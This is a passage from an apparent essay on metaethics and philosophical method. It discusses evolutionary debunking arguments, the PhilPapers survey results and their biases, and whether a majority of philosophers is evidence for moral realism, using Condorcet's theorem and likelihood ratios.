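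The research weakens the claim that morality obviously seems objective to everyone. *Moral progress, knowledge and error* reports that even a sample of philosophers and philosophy students attributed less objectivity to moral progress and knowledge than to science, although most philosophers in the PhilPapers Surveys lean towards moral realism. David Brink, a realist, has said that his claim was about what people presuppose when they argue about morality and change their minds, and that he never meant to predict the result of a Gallup poll. That may be right, but he then needs evidence about how people argue, and philosophers have offered very little.

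Surveys are more directly relevant to expressivism, which is partly a theory of what moral sentences mean. About three-quarters of the answers in Pölzler and Wright's study treated moral sentences as capable of being true or false, and in another paper Pölzler and Wright use ordinary people's intuitions to argue against non-cognitivism. Modern expressivists reply that calling it true that torture is wrong is just another way of saying that torture is wrong, so they expect people to talk about moral truth.

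### Beliefs that would have evolved anyway

Almost everyone thinks that parents should look after their children and that people should repay kindness. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Sharon Street argued that these beliefs are widespread because ancestors who were inclined to hold them left more descendants. She then asked realists how natural selection is related to objective moral truth.

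If realists say that evolution's influence on our moral beliefs has no relation to the moral truths, then those beliefs could be true only by coincidence. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides decide the course. If realists instead say that selection favoured people who could detect moral truths, they are proposing a scientific hypothesis. A simpler hypothesis is that people who cared for their children had more surviving children, whether or not they were right to care. If selection was just as sure to make us believe that we should care for our children even if that belief were false, our holding it is no evidence that it is true.

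Street's empirical premise is that selection strongly influenced what people value. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* cites two findings as evidence that morality has innate foundations. Babies who watched one puppet help a character and another hinder it tended to reach for the helper, and Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argued from people's performance on a reasoning puzzle that human minds have an evolved specialisation for moral judgement. The first finding now looks doubtful. In a similar experiment that Kelsey Lucca and colleagues published in 2024, 49 per cent of babies across 37 laboratories chose the helper. Street's premise doesn't depend on that finding, since it is hard to believe that selection had nothing to do with parents' love of their children. It is less clear that selection explains why many people think they have duties to hens or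 to strangers on other continents.

Realists sometimes say that people reached such beliefs by reasoning. Street answers that people who reason about morality use some moral beliefs to correct others, and that natural selection has also influenced the beliefs they use. This seems right, but it doesn't follow that every belief is equally suspect. An explanation of why people favour their relatives gives us no particular reason to doubt the belief that relatives and strangers matter equally.

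David Enoch instead replies by assuming that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection favours beliefs that help people survive, so it will tend to make them value survival and the things that promote it. If those things are in fact good, many of their beliefs about what is good will be true even though moral facts had no effect on anyone, and there is no coincidence to explain. However, selection would have given us the belief that survival is good whether or not it was true. Enoch could say that we also have to rely on our eyes to show that eyesight is reliable. But the belief that survival is good faces no test comparable to checking sight against touch, which our eyes would have failed if things had regularly felt quite different from how they looked.

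Horn reaches a similar verdict. He develops a general strategy for escaping Street's dilemma, but argues that it doesn't rescue realism from the wider problem of how we could know moral truths. Street's argument doesn't show that there are no objective moral truths, and she thinks some things really are valuable, because of the attitudes of the people who value them. But if objective moral truths exist and nobody can know them, realism is what Russ Shafer-Landau, quoted by Horn, calls "a logically coherent position that contains about zero appeal".

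### The case that none of this matters

Some realists think that all such research is beside the point. Ronald Dworkin defended this view in *Objectivity and Truth* (1996) and later in *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011). He relied on a principle of David Hume's, who couldn't see how a claim about what ought to be could be, in words that Boston Review quotes, "a deduction from others, which are entirely different from it". Dworkin's argument is roughly:

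1. If nothing is objectively wrong, then slavery is not objectively wrong.
2. "Slavery is not objectively wrong" is itself a moral claim.
3. No moral claim follows from facts about the world alone.
4. So no facts about brains, cultures or evolution could by themselves show that nothing is objectively wrong.

On this view, someone who wants to show that slavery isn't wrong must give a moral argument, for example that it does no harm. No fact about how people came to condemn slavery would count as a moral argument.

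An error theorist can reject the second premise. When she denies that slavery is wrong, she doesn't mean that it is permissible, because she thinks that claims about what is permissible are false as well. Her denial is therefore not itself a moral claim. The conclusion also doesn't rule out using facts about the world as evidence about morality, because Hume's principle only limits what can be deduced from those facts. A vapour trail can be evidence of a proton even though nobody can deduce from the trail that there was one.

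Enoch, in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), gives a better reason for doubting that moral truths have to explain anything. A woman deciding whether to become a lawyer or a pianist is trying to find out which she has more reason to do, not just waiting to see which she will prefer, and that makes sense only if there is an answer. Enoch thinks that we can't avoid deliberating in this way, and he argues that this entitles us to believe in truths about reasons, just as physicists are entitled to believe in electrons because they need them to explain things. One might object that a lost sailor may need to believe that land is near in order to keep rowing, but his need isn't evidence that it is. Enoch replies that our need for explanations doesn't guarantee that there are any, either. This is a serious reply, although physicists' explanations also lead to predictions that can fail.

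Derek Parfit, in *On What Matters* (2011), compared moral truths to those of logic and mathematics. Nobody thinks the number 7 has to affect our brains before we can know that it is prime. Harman had already considered this comparison and pointed out that physicists use mathematics to explain what they observe, whereas nobody needs a moral principle to explain an observation. But if Enoch is right, that difference doesn't matter.

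Enoch's position, if we accept it, answers Harman completely, because it denies that moral truths must explain observations before we can believe in them. It doesn't help Boyd, who wanted moral facts to be part of the world that scientists study. His theory could therefore fail if human goods turned out not to form a cluster. Enoch can also set aside surveys of ordinary people, because an objective truth doesn't depend on how many people believe in it. But a realist who dismisses the surveys for this reason can't then argue that realism is probably true because morality seems objective to most people.

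The argument from motivation is different, because expressivists use it to support a claim about what kind of mental state a moral judgement is. That claim implies nothing about slavery, so expressivists can condemn slavery as firmly as Dworkin did. Realists therefore have to dispute one of the argument's premises, and evidence about patients like EVR may help them do so.

The independence of moral truth only partly protects it from Mackie's argument. A moral claim can be true even if people will never agree about it, but permanent disagreement would make it harder to believe that anyone can recognise such truths. Parfit accepted this. He thought that people in ideal conditions would mostly come to agree about what matters, and that strong evidence that they would not would be a serious problem for his view.

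Dworkin's and Enoch's arguments help least against Street, who can grant that moral truths would exist no matter what had evolved. She asks how our beliefs came to match them. If moral truths have no effects, they can't have led our ancestors, and can't lead us, to correct mistaken moral beliefs.

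## What surveys of philosophers have asked and found

Philosophers still disagree about the zombie argument, Street's argument and most of the others, and surveys can show how they divide. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers from around the world 100 questions. Their 2009 survey had 30 questions and covered a much smaller group. The 2020 survey is still the most recent, according to PhilPapers, the online index of philosophy that hosts the results.

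### Who took part and what they could answer

Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 people to take their survey. About 6,100 had regular posts in philosophy departments in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the UK or the US. The rest worked in other countries and had published philosophy in English at least once, so a philosopher in Japan who wrote only in Japanese could not take part. Bourget and Chalmers lacked good information about such philosophers, and they took most of their questions from English-language philosophy.

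Of those invited, 1,785 (23 per cent) completed the survey. More than half of them worked in the US. Eighty per cent said they belonged to the analytic tradition, which dominates philosophy departments in English-speaking countries.

Everyone answered 40 main questions and at least 10 more, which the survey software chose at random from the other 60. People could then continue, and 925 answered all 100. The questions were very short, and one read, in full, "Mind: physicalism or non-physicalism?" Respondents could accept an answer or lean towards it, judge each option separately, write in an alternative, or say that they were undecided or didn't know enough about the issue. Bourget and Chalmers (2013), in *What Do Philosophers Believe?*, defend this style, arguing that longer descriptions would have had their own ambiguities and that people would have reported the results with brief labels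 anyway.

The headline percentages combine people who accept a view with people who only lean towards it, which makes philosophers look more decided than they are. In 2009, for example, 32 per cent accepted moral realism and 24 per cent leaned towards it, for a headline figure of 56 per cent. The figures for physicalism were similar, with 35 per cent accepting it and 22 per cent leaning towards it.

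### Two biases in the replies

Bourget and Chalmers identify two ways in which the replies may misrepresent the profession. One is enthusiast bias, which arises because the people who chose to answer more than 50 questions differ from those who stopped there. It affects only the 60 additional questions and is easy to remove by counting only the answers people gave as part of their compulsory 50.

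Respondent bias arises when the people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. To estimate it, Bourget and Chalmers looked up the publications of everyone they invited and guessed people's gender from their first names. The share of specialists in metaphysics, epistemology and related fields was about one and a half times as high among respondents as among everyone invited, and the share of women was about three-quarters as high. Bourget and Chalmers then gave more weight to answers from underrepresented groups.

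These corrections make little difference to the main results. If we count everyone who saw each question, including those who skipped it, physicalism falls from 50.4 to 48.5 per cent and moral realism from 59.8 to 57.7. Dualism, an answer to one of the additional questions, falls from 19.4 to 15.1 per cent after both corrections. The largest change is to a logic question, where the share who think contradictions can't be true falls by more than nine points.

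But reweighting can correct only for differences that someone has measured. Suppose that 52 per cent of the people who replied are physicalists but only 40 per cent of those who didn't reply. The figure for everyone invited would then be:

0.23 × 52 + 0.77 × 40 ≈ 43 per cent

Nobody knows whether there is a gap like this. Philosophers who find the choice between physicalism and non-physicalism crude could plausibly be less willing to spend an hour on such questions. If so, the survey exaggerates how many philosophers take a side.

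Question order seems to be less of a problem. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had found that it affects philosophers' judgements about trolley cases, and it did here too. Among those who chose a side, 89 per cent would divert a trolley to kill one person instead of five if they saw this question before the one about pushing a man off a bridge, compared with 78 per cent if they saw it after. Bourget and Chalmers also tested nine other pairs of related questions, including the pair on physicalism and the hard problem of consciousness, and found no effects distinguishable from chance.

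### Mind and morality

PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives these percentages for the questions closest to the two central questions. The percentages exclude people who skipped a question or said they didn't know enough about it.

| Question | Share who accept or lean towards each answer |
|---|---|
| Mind | Physicalism 52%, non-physicalism 32% |
| Zombies | Conceivable but not possible 37%, possible 24%, inconceivable 16% |
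| Consciousness | Functionalism 33%, dualism 22%, identity theory 13%, panpsychism 8%, eliminativism 5% |
| Metaethics | Moral realism 62%, moral anti-realism 26% |
| Morality | Naturalist realism 32%, non-naturalism 27%, constructivism 21%, expressivism 11%, error theory 5% |

About a thousand people answered the questions on consciousness and morality, and between 1,600 and 1,750 answered each of the others. The remaining respondents gave another answer, such as "undecided", and a few endorsed more than one view.

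About 61 per cent accept the first premise of the zombie argument, that zombies are conceivable, but most of these people deny that zombies are possible. This is the most common answer, and the usual physicalist one. 556 people rejected physicalism but only 393 said that zombies are possible, so at least 163 people rejected physicalism without accepting the possibility that Chalmers infers from conceivability. The zombie argument can't be their reason. Some of them may have religious reasons, since people who believe in God are much less likely to be physicalists.

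Of the philosophers surveyed, 62 per cent said there is a hard problem of consciousness and 30 per cent said there isn't. So many of the sample were physicalists that quite a few physicalists seem to think there is a hard problem but that it doesn't refute their view.

In metaethics, 62 per cent of respondents called themselves realists, but realists disagree about whether scientists can study moral facts, which matters more than realism itself for whether the subject is empirical. Naturalist realists and non-naturalists, who take opposite sides on this question, were almost equally numerous. At most 58 per cent chose one of these two views, so some of the self-described realists are probably constructivists. Respondents were also almost evenly divided on motivational internalism, the premise about motivation that expressivists rely on, with 41 per cent accepting it and 39 per cent rejecting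 it.

### Which methods philosophers favour

Another question was which philosophical methods are the most useful or important. Respondents judged each method separately, so they could favour as many as they liked.

| Method | Favour | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual analysis | 71% | 12% |
| Empirical philosophy | 60% | 14% |
| Formal philosophy | 56% | 13% |
| Intuition-based philosophy | 49% | 29% |
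| Linguistic philosophy | 46% | 22% |
| Conceptual engineering | 39% | 21% |
| Experimental philosophy | 33% | 36% |

Formal philosophers use logic and mathematics, and conceptual engineers try to improve our concepts instead of describing the ones we have. Since 71 per cent of respondents favour conceptual analysis and 60 per cent favour empirical philosophy, at least 31 per cent must favour both. Many philosophers evidently don't regard these as rivals. Far fewer respondents favour experimental philosophy than empirical philosophy, perhaps because philosophers can want to use findings from neuroscience or biology without thinking that they should run surveys about Gettier cases.

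Of the philosophers surveyed, 50 per cent supported naturalism about method and 31 per cent opposed it. But 73 per cent believed in a priori knowledge, including at least 266 of the 777 naturalists. These naturalists may think, as Papineau is inclined to, that basic logic is a priori but that this doesn't help with philosophical problems. Or they may mean something weaker by "naturalism" than that philosophy has no separate source of evidence. The distinction between analytic and synthetic truths, which Quine attacked, was also accepted by 62 per cent.

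Philosophers' citation habits have changed in the direction of these answers. According to Daily Nous' *Philosophy* (2026), Michael Prinzing of Wake Forest University used an AI model to classify the citations in 38,442 articles from 21 leading philosophy journals. In the early 1970s, fewer than 10 per cent of articles cited any empirical source, but by the 2020s more than half did. However, an article can cite a psychology experiment without its argument depending on the result.

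A survey from 2014 gives a better idea of where philosophers think science matters. Turri's *Perceptions of Philosophical Inquiry* reports answers from 603 people. Most were readers of two philosophy blogs, and 57 per cent had a doctorate. For each of ten areas of philosophy, they rated how far they agreed that the area's central place in the subject depends on its "being integrated with the relevant natural, cognitive or social sciences". The scale ran from 1 (complete disagreement) to 7 (complete agreement).

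The average rating was 5.91 for philosophy of science, 5.60 for philosophy of mind, 4.29 for metaphysics, 3.98 for ethics, 3.10 for logic and 2.77 for the history of philosophy. The most common rating for philosophy of mind was 7. The average for ethics was close to the midpoint of 4 because people disagreed widely. This surprised Turri, who thinks ethical theories should take account of facts about what people and animals are like and what is good for them.

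These ratings fit the idea that empirical premises matter more in philosophy of mind than in ethics. But the list didn't include metaethics, and people may have rated ethics with questions about euthanasia or poverty in mind. Turri also points out that some people may have taken the statement to be about how philosophers work now, and others about how they should work. On either reading, the ratings don't show whether people think scientists could settle the main questions.

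### Views that go together

Bourget and Chalmers also measured how far one answer predicts another. They scored each answer from −2 for rejecting a view to 2 for accepting it, and calculated the correlation, *r*, between the scores for different views. An *r* of 1 means the scores rise together perfectly, 0 means they have no linear relationship, and −1 means one falls exactly as the other rises.

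Even a fairly low correlation can reflect a noticeable difference. In 2009, the correlation (*r*) between naturalism about method and non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements aren't beliefs, was 0.20. Bourget and Chalmers note that 70 per cent of non-cognitivists were naturalists, compared with 52 per cent of cognitivists.

Philosophers' opinions about whether consciousness is physical are closely connected with their opinions about how to do philosophy. In the 2020 survey, the correlation between physicalism and naturalism about method was 0.62, one of the highest found. In a group where everyone answered yes or no and half the people held each view, a correlation of that size would mean that 81 per cent of the naturalists would be physicalists, compared with 19 per cent of the others.

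Naturalism and physicalism may be correlated for several reasons. Philosophers who rely on science may find the causal argument for physicalism persuasive. People who are already physicalists may like a method that supports their view. Religion, or some other third factor, may influence both, since belief in God has a correlation of −0.52 with physicalism and −0.47 with naturalism. Some respondents may also have taken "naturalism" to mean that nothing exists outside nature, which would make the two questions overlap.

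Philosophers who want their subject to be continuous with science also tend to reject moral facts that science can't study. The correlation between naturalism about method and non-naturalism about morality is −0.58. These philosophers agree less about whether there are moral facts of another kind. In 2009 the correlation between naturalism and moral anti-realism was only 0.29.

Bourget and Chalmers looked for the ten answers that best predict all the others, and even these accounted for only about 12 per cent of the variation, so these connections don't divide philosophers into two camps. If we know that a philosopher is a naturalist, we can infer a good deal about her view of the mind but very little about her views on most other topics.

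### What changed between 2009 and 2020

Physicalists made up 56.5 per cent of respondents in 2009 and 52 per cent in 2020, but the difference isn't evidence of a decline because the two surveys covered different people. PhilPapers warns readers not to compare the surveys' main results directly. In 2009 Bourget and Chalmers invited 1,972 philosophers from 99 leading departments, and 931 (47 per cent) completed the survey.

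To compare the results with those from 2009, Bourget and Chalmers selected 100 departments from the 2020 survey by similar standards. Support for physicalism in these departments rose from 56.5 to 57.4 per cent, and support for moral realism rose from 56.4 to 59.9 per cent. The largest changes were on other questions, such as what people mean when they say that someone knows something. Philosophers' answers to the two central questions therefore changed little over eleven years of consciousness research and experimental philosophy.

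Among philosophers who took part both times, support for physicalism fell from 61.1 to 59.3 per cent and for moral realism rose from 54.9 to 56.4. Most changes in this group were equally small. These small changes don't quite show that philosophers rarely change their minds, though Bourget and Chalmers say they tend to confirm that common impression. If twenty people gave up physicalism and twenty others adopted it, the total would stay the same although forty people had changed their minds. The published totals do show that philosophers didn't move together in one direction, the way one might expect if they had all met a decisive argument or discovery.

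Opinion in a department can also change when people leave and others replace them. In the comparable departments, belief in a priori knowledge rose from 71.1 to 74.8 per cent, but among the philosophers who answered both surveys it fell from 73.9 to 71.5. Support for naturalism fell from 49.8 to 43.2 per cent in the departments but rose slightly among those who answered both surveys. Part of the difference may be due to who replied in each year. But younger philosophers hold some views more often than older ones, including non-naturalism about morality, so new appointments probably explain some of it.

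### What philosophers think their colleagues believe

In 2009 Bourget and Chalmers also ran a metasurvey, in which philosophers guessed the results of the main survey. In total, 216 people from the 99 departments took part. Bourget and Chalmers left out "other" answers when they compared the guesses with the actual results, so the figures for actual support are higher here.

| View | Average guess | Actual support |
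|---|---|---|
| Physicalism | 72% | 68% |
| Naturalism about method | 67% | 66% |
| Moral realism | 53% | 67% |
| There is a priori knowledge | 62% | 80% |
| There is an analytic–synthetic distinction | 50% | 71% |
| Aesthetic value is subjective | 68% | 46% |

The philosophers' guesses about their colleagues' views were off by about 15 percentage points on average. Individuals were often wrong even where the average guess was nearly right. For naturalism, the guesses that were too high and too low almost cancelled out, but a typical philosopher was still off by about 13 points. The philosophers also slightly underestimated how many of their colleagues agreed with them, though one might expect people to overestimate this.

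Philosophers' estimates of their colleagues' opinions were least accurate for some views that famous philosophers had attacked. Students read Quine's criticism of the analytic–synthetic distinction, and philosophers may have assumed it had persuaded more of their colleagues than it had. Similarly, the arguments of Mackie and Harman may make moral realism seem less popular than it is.

Such mistakes can affect what philosophers write. Bourget and Chalmers suggest that philosophers take for granted the views they think most others hold, whether or not most others do. They imagine a philosopher who accepts the analytic–synthetic distinction and could use it to improve an article, but leaves it out because she believes that most of her colleagues reject it. If many philosophers do this, a view that most of them accept can look discredited in print. The metasurvey doesn't show how often this happens,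 and the 216 people who took part may not be typical. But it gives us good reason not to trust a philosopher who tells us from memory what most philosophers think.

### Agreement about practical questions

Philosophers agree more about many particular cases than about general theories. In the 2020 survey, 89 per cent said that some cats are conscious and 80 per cent denied that any plants are, although only 52 per cent were physicalists. They agreed less about fish and flies, with 65 per cent saying that some fish are conscious and 35 per cent saying the same of flies.

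Ethics shows the same pattern. In two smaller surveys, ethicists gave their views on about a hundred mostly practical issues. The first drew its respondents from two philosophy blogs, and 364 of them had at least a master's degree in philosophy. The second was meant to avoid relying on volunteers from blogs. Invitations went to 136 ethicists at 28 randomly chosen American universities and colleges, and 48 replied.

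In the first survey, 91 per cent of those with a definite opinion thought abortion should be legal in the first three months of pregnancy. Of those who knew the literature on punishment, 85 per cent thought capital punishment should be illegal. In the second survey, 98 per cent said governments are justified in allowing same-sex marriage, and everyone said slavery is wrong. The ethicists were much more divided about which general theory of right and wrong is best, abortion in the last three months, and whether to keep animals in zoos.

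Leaving out undecided people makes the agreement look stronger. The 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which includes them, still found large majorities on two of these questions. Eighty-two per cent said that abortion in the first three months is permissible, and 75 per cent said that capital punishment is not. Respondents were more divided about eating meat and other animal products. Forty-eight per cent thought it permissible to eat meat, 26 per cent thought we may eat animal products such as eggs but not meat, and 18 per cent rejected both.

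Agreement on such questions is little evidence for or against moral realism, since expressivists can oppose the death penalty as firmly as realists do. Most philosophers seem to think some people are better than others at answering practical questions. *An empirical perspective on moral expertise* reports that the vast majority of its 4,087 respondents in 96 countries believe in moral expertise, though they disagree about what it consists of.

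The ethicists' agreement might also come from their politics. In the two smaller surveys, liberals outnumbered conservatives by about ten to one. Many of the conservatives disagreed with their party on some issues. In the first survey, 47 per cent of them thought that capital punishment should be illegal and 55 per cent wanted stricter gun laws, though only 10 per cent called themselves pro-choice. Ethicists who oppose the death penalty or support abortion rights may have held those opinions before they studied any philosophy, and a survey of their present views can't show whether studying it changed them.

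## Whether a majority of philosophers is evidence for its view

In the 2020 survey, 62 per cent of respondents favoured moral realism and 26 per cent anti-realism. Suppose someone who has never studied metaethics is almost sure that there are no objective moral truths, then sees these figures. If a similar majority of doctors favoured a treatment she doubted, she would have good reason to reconsider. Philosophers disagree about whether the majority for moral realism also gives her good reason to reconsider.

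### What people have made of the figures

In 2010, the philosopher Toby Ord used the 2009 results in an argument on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning. In a comment on the post *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, he complained that many people there gave moral realism almost no chance of being true, although 56.3 per cent of philosophers favoured it and only 27.7 per cent favoured anti-realism. He couldn't see how even an expert could reasonably have a confidence below 30 or above 70 per cent. He thought a non-expert could hardly reach 50 per cent confidence in anti-realism, let alone the 98 per cent he took to be typical of the forum.

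*Two Dogmas of LessWrong* makes the same complaint and adds that most people who have studied the question carefully are moral realists, which it takes as a good reason to think realism true, because crowds tend to be wiser than individuals. But the essay also rejects physicalism, which more philosophers accept than reject. Its author can reply that the arguments against physicalism are strong enough to outweigh the majority, but an anti-realist can say the same about the arguments against realism.

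Bourget and Chalmers are more cautious about their own survey. They think it will interest historians and can correct philosophers' mistaken claims about what their colleagues believe. The survey might also be a guide to the truth if philosophers tend to converge on the truth, but they don't claim that it is one, because they think it is unclear whether philosophers do.

One person who replied to Ord took the majority for moral realism as a reason to trust philosophers less, rather than as evidence for realism, because realism looked like nonsense to them. They were happy to defer to mathematicians and scientists, but could make no sense of a moral claim being "simply true, full stop", and asked what experiment could show that it was.

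This reply can be good reasoning, though it sounds like an excuse for ignoring experts. Suppose a woman thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that philosophers are good judges of such questions, meaning that their majority would be right nine times in ten, and a 20 per cent chance that their majority is no better than a coin toss. If she starts out undecided about realism, learning that most philosophers accept it raises her confidence in it from 50 to 82 per cent and doesn't change her opinion of philosophers. If she starts with 2 per cent confidence in realism, it rises to about 9 per cent, and her confidence that philosophers are good judges falls from 80 to 48 per cent.

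So the reply is only as good as the reasons for starting at 2 per cent. The lack of an experiment is a poor reason, since we know without one that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The claim that realism makes no sense would be a better reason, but error theorists, who also reject realism, understand it well enough to call it false.

Another commenter asked what would stop people from using this argument against any experts they disliked. The only reply was that amateurs shouldn't become so sure of things in the first place. Some proposed giving more weight to philosophers who had answered other questions correctly, which works only if we already know some of the answers.

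### Counting votes

The majority's value as evidence is its likelihood ratio, or how much more probable such a majority is if realism is true than if it is false. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved a theorem that seems to make this ratio enormous. Suppose the members of a group vote on a question with two possible answers, and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right. Suppose also that their votes are independent, so that one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Then the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 55 per cent of the time, the majority of 101 voters is right about 84 per cent of the time, and the majority of 1,001 voters more than 99.9 per cent of the time. If each is right only 45 per cent of the time, the majority is more likely to be wrong the larger the group is.

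In the 2020 survey, 1,516 people chose a side on moral realism, 1,067 for it and 449 against, so 70 per cent of them were realists. If each has a probability *p* of being right, whichever answer is true, and their opinions are independent, the likelihood ratio is:

(*p* / (1 − *p*))^(1067 − 449)

With *p* = 0.55, this is about 7 × 10^53. Someone who had given realism a one-in-a-billion chance would have to become practically certain of it.

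This result is not believable, and the survey's figures show why. If realism is true and each of 1,516 philosophers independently has a 55 per cent chance of recognising this, we should expect about 834 realists, and the total would rarely differ from that by more than 40. The actual number was 1,067. So either individual philosophers are much better judges than the example assumes, or something besides the truth has influenced many of them in the same direction.

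There are plenty of candidates for the latter. Philosophers read the same books, learn from the same teachers and referee one another's articles. Statisticians have a rough way to allow for this. If *n* people's opinions have an average correlation of *r* with one another, beyond what the truth of the matter explains, they carry about as much information as this number of independent opinions:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

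With *n* = 1,516 and *r* = 0.1, the result is about ten. If ten independent people split seven to three, and each is right 55 per cent of the time, the likelihood ratio is (0.55 / 0.45)^4, or about 2.2. An undecided reader should then raise her confidence in realism from 50 to 69 per cent, and a reader who began at 2 per cent should raise hers to about 4. A bigger survey would hardly help, because with the same correlation even a million philosophers would count as only about ten independent ones.

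The inputs here are invented, since nobody has measured how reliable philosophers are about moral realism or how correlated their errors are. The formula is also an approximation, because it strictly applies only to the precision of an average. But the example shows how much the result depends on the inputs. The table gives the likelihood ratio for a seven-to-three majority under different assumptions.

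| Correlation | Independent voices | Each right 45% of the time | 50% | 55% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.2 | 1 | 5.0 | 26 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.45 | 1 | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.67 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

If philosophers would split seven to three in favour of moral realism whether or not there were objective moral truths, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the majority is no evidence for realism. The ratio is also close to 1 if philosophy attracts people who already favour realism. Suppose 70 per cent of philosophers would favour realism if it were true and 65 per cent if it were false. If ten philosophers judge independently and split seven to three for realism, the ratio is less than 1.1.

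The share of philosophers who hold a view is therefore not the probability that it is true. In the example, an undecided reader ends up 69 per cent confident in realism, close to the 70 per cent of philosophers who are realists. That is a coincidence, because the same 70 per cent could justify near certainty or no change in the reader's confidence.

### Whether philosophers do better than chance

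Smith (2024) examines whether philosophers meet Condorcet's conditions in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*. She concludes that even wide agreement among them would usually be no evidence of who is right.

Smith isn't much worried about independence. David Estlund has shown that a majority can be good evidence even when some voters follow opinion leaders, because the effect is like having a smaller group. Philosophers also rarely adopt a view just because someone else holds it, since they read the arguments and judge for themselves.

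But people who judge for themselves can still make the same mistakes. Smith herself mentions the philosopher G. A. Cohen's observation that most of his contemporaries at Oxford believed in the analytic–synthetic distinction, while most people of his generation who had studied at Harvard, where Quine taught, did not. Presumably they had all thought about the arguments. Yet at least one group was mostly wrong, and asking more of its members would not have revealed the mistake. Smith uses the example to show how early people become attached to their views, but it also suggests that the correlation between philosophers' opinions may be high.

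Her main doubt is about competence:

1. For many philosophical questions, we lack good reason to think that philosophers are right more than half the time on average.
2. If we lack good reason to think this about a group, agreement within the group is uninformative.
3. So, for many philosophical questions, agreement among philosophers is uninformative.

Smith supports the first premise with research on how people treat evidence about things they already believe. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed supporters and opponents of capital punishment two invented studies, one finding that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Each side found the study it agreed with more convincing. Later research suggests that intelligent people are no less prone to this bias. If philosophers are like everyone else, those who start with a strong opinion will mostly keep it, so how often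 they are right depends on how often they started out right. That may not be a problem when the question is whether there is a world outside our minds, since most people start out believing that there is. On other questions, we couldn't tell whether philosophers started out right without already knowing the answer.

Some philosophers change their minds, as Jackson did when he gave up his argument about Mary and accepted physicalism. Smith replies that the bias is only a tendency and that such conversions are rare. Scientists have the same bias, but they usually agree about what counts as evidence, and the evidence accumulates. Supporters of phlogiston kept adjusting their theory until it became too hard to fit to the experimental results. Philosophers don't agree about whether intuitions are evidence.

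The first premise is plausible, but the second is too strong. We can be unsure whether philosophers do better than chance and still think it somewhat more likely than not. Suppose there is a 60 per cent probability that each philosopher is right 60 per cent of the time about questions like moral realism, and a 40 per cent probability that each is right only 40 per cent of the time. A seven-to-three majority among ten independent philosophers then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, which is weak evidence for the majority's view. On these assumptions, no majority, however large, could have a ratio above 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. Once a group is fairly large, the strength of the evidence depends far more on how confident we are in the group's competence than on the size of its majority.

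Smith thinks that bias does less harm to narrow or technical questions, because few people have strong opinions about the rules of modal logic before they study it. Her examples of broad questions, whose answers affect many others, include whether moral realism is true. So a majority on a technical point may be better evidence than an equally large majority on one of the questions outsiders most want answered.

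### Whether philosophers converge

A good track record would be a reason to trust the majority. If philosophers were even slightly better than chance and kept correcting one another's mistakes, we might expect their views to converge over time. Chalmers (2014) argues in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* that there has been no "large collective convergence to the truth on the big questions of philosophy", such as how mind and body are related and what the fundamental principles of morality are. By "large" he means as large as in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology.

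In the 2009 survey, the leading answer had less than 60 per cent support on 23 of the 30 questions. This shows that philosophers disagreed at one time, but not that they have failed to converge, so Chalmers would like to have similar surveys from 1809 and 1909. Without them, he compares two lists of problems. The mathematician David Hilbert published 23 problems in 1900, and by 2014 mathematicians had clearly solved about ten and partly solved another seven. Philosophers had not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*.

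Chalmers's explanation is that philosophers can nearly always deny a premise. A mathematician who rejects a proof has to reject an axiom or find a mistake, and a chemist who rejects a well-repeated observation loses her colleagues' respect. A physicalist who rejects the zombie argument need only deny that everything conceivable is possible, which is a much smaller concession. Chalmers admits that philosophers sometimes start from a conclusion they reject and work backwards to find a premise to deny. The usual result is "sophisticated disagreement", in which each side has a more careful version of its view. Arguments do refute some theories, as Gettier's did, but they rarely eliminate any of the main answers to a big question.

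He thinks philosophers have moved somewhat towards atheism, for instance, and to a smaller degree towards physicalism. If they moved towards the truth, perhaps 10 to 20 per cent more philosophers now have true beliefs about the big questions of 1809. But dualists will say the move towards physicalism was a step backwards. The trend can't show that philosophers are reliable unless we know independently which side is right.

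Daniel Stoljar is more optimistic. According to Dellsén, Lawler and Norton's *Would Disagreement Undermine Progress?*, he thinks that philosophers have solved many earlier problems and that we overlook this because new problems have taken over the old names. There have been several mind–body problems, and philosophers agree about how to solve some of them. One example might be the objection from the meaning of "sensation", which Place answered in 1956 and hardly anyone would press now. Other optimists point out that economists don't agree about their big questions either.

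Stoljar's reply gives outsiders some reason to trust philosophers about which arguments have failed. It gives them less reason to trust the majority about whether pain is physical, since dropping a bad objection to physicalism doesn't show that physicalism is true. The comparison with economists offers limited reassurance, because people don't think a narrow majority of economists usually settles a question.

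Dellsén and colleagues argue that a field can progress while its members disagree, even if their disagreement grows. Some philosophers may be getting closer to the truth without persuading the others. But widespread disagreement makes it hard to tell which developments are progress. The possibility of progress may therefore comfort a philosopher who hopes to be contributing to it, but it doesn't help an outsider decide whom to believe.

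Keren gives another response in *Disagreement, Progress, and the Goal of Philosophy*, arguing that if philosophy has a primary goal, it is to understand philosophical problems rather than to know the answers. Someone could know that moral realism is true and have little idea why. Many philosophers seem to agree with Keren. In 2020, 56 per cent of respondents chose understanding as the most important aim of philosophy and 42 per cent chose truth or knowledge, with some choosing both. If Keren is right, philosophers may have made a great deal of progress. But people can understand a problem very well and still disagree about its solution, so an outsider who wants the answer should expect less help from a majority.

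Helton (2024), in *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect*, goes further and argues that lasting agreement would be a bad sign. She imagines a community of thousands of philosophers who have agreed for centuries about what we can know and how we should live, and who argue only over details. She also imagines a second community that has argued about everything for just as long. Helton thinks something must have gone wrong in the first community, perhaps because its members are closed-minded, while the second may be flourishing.

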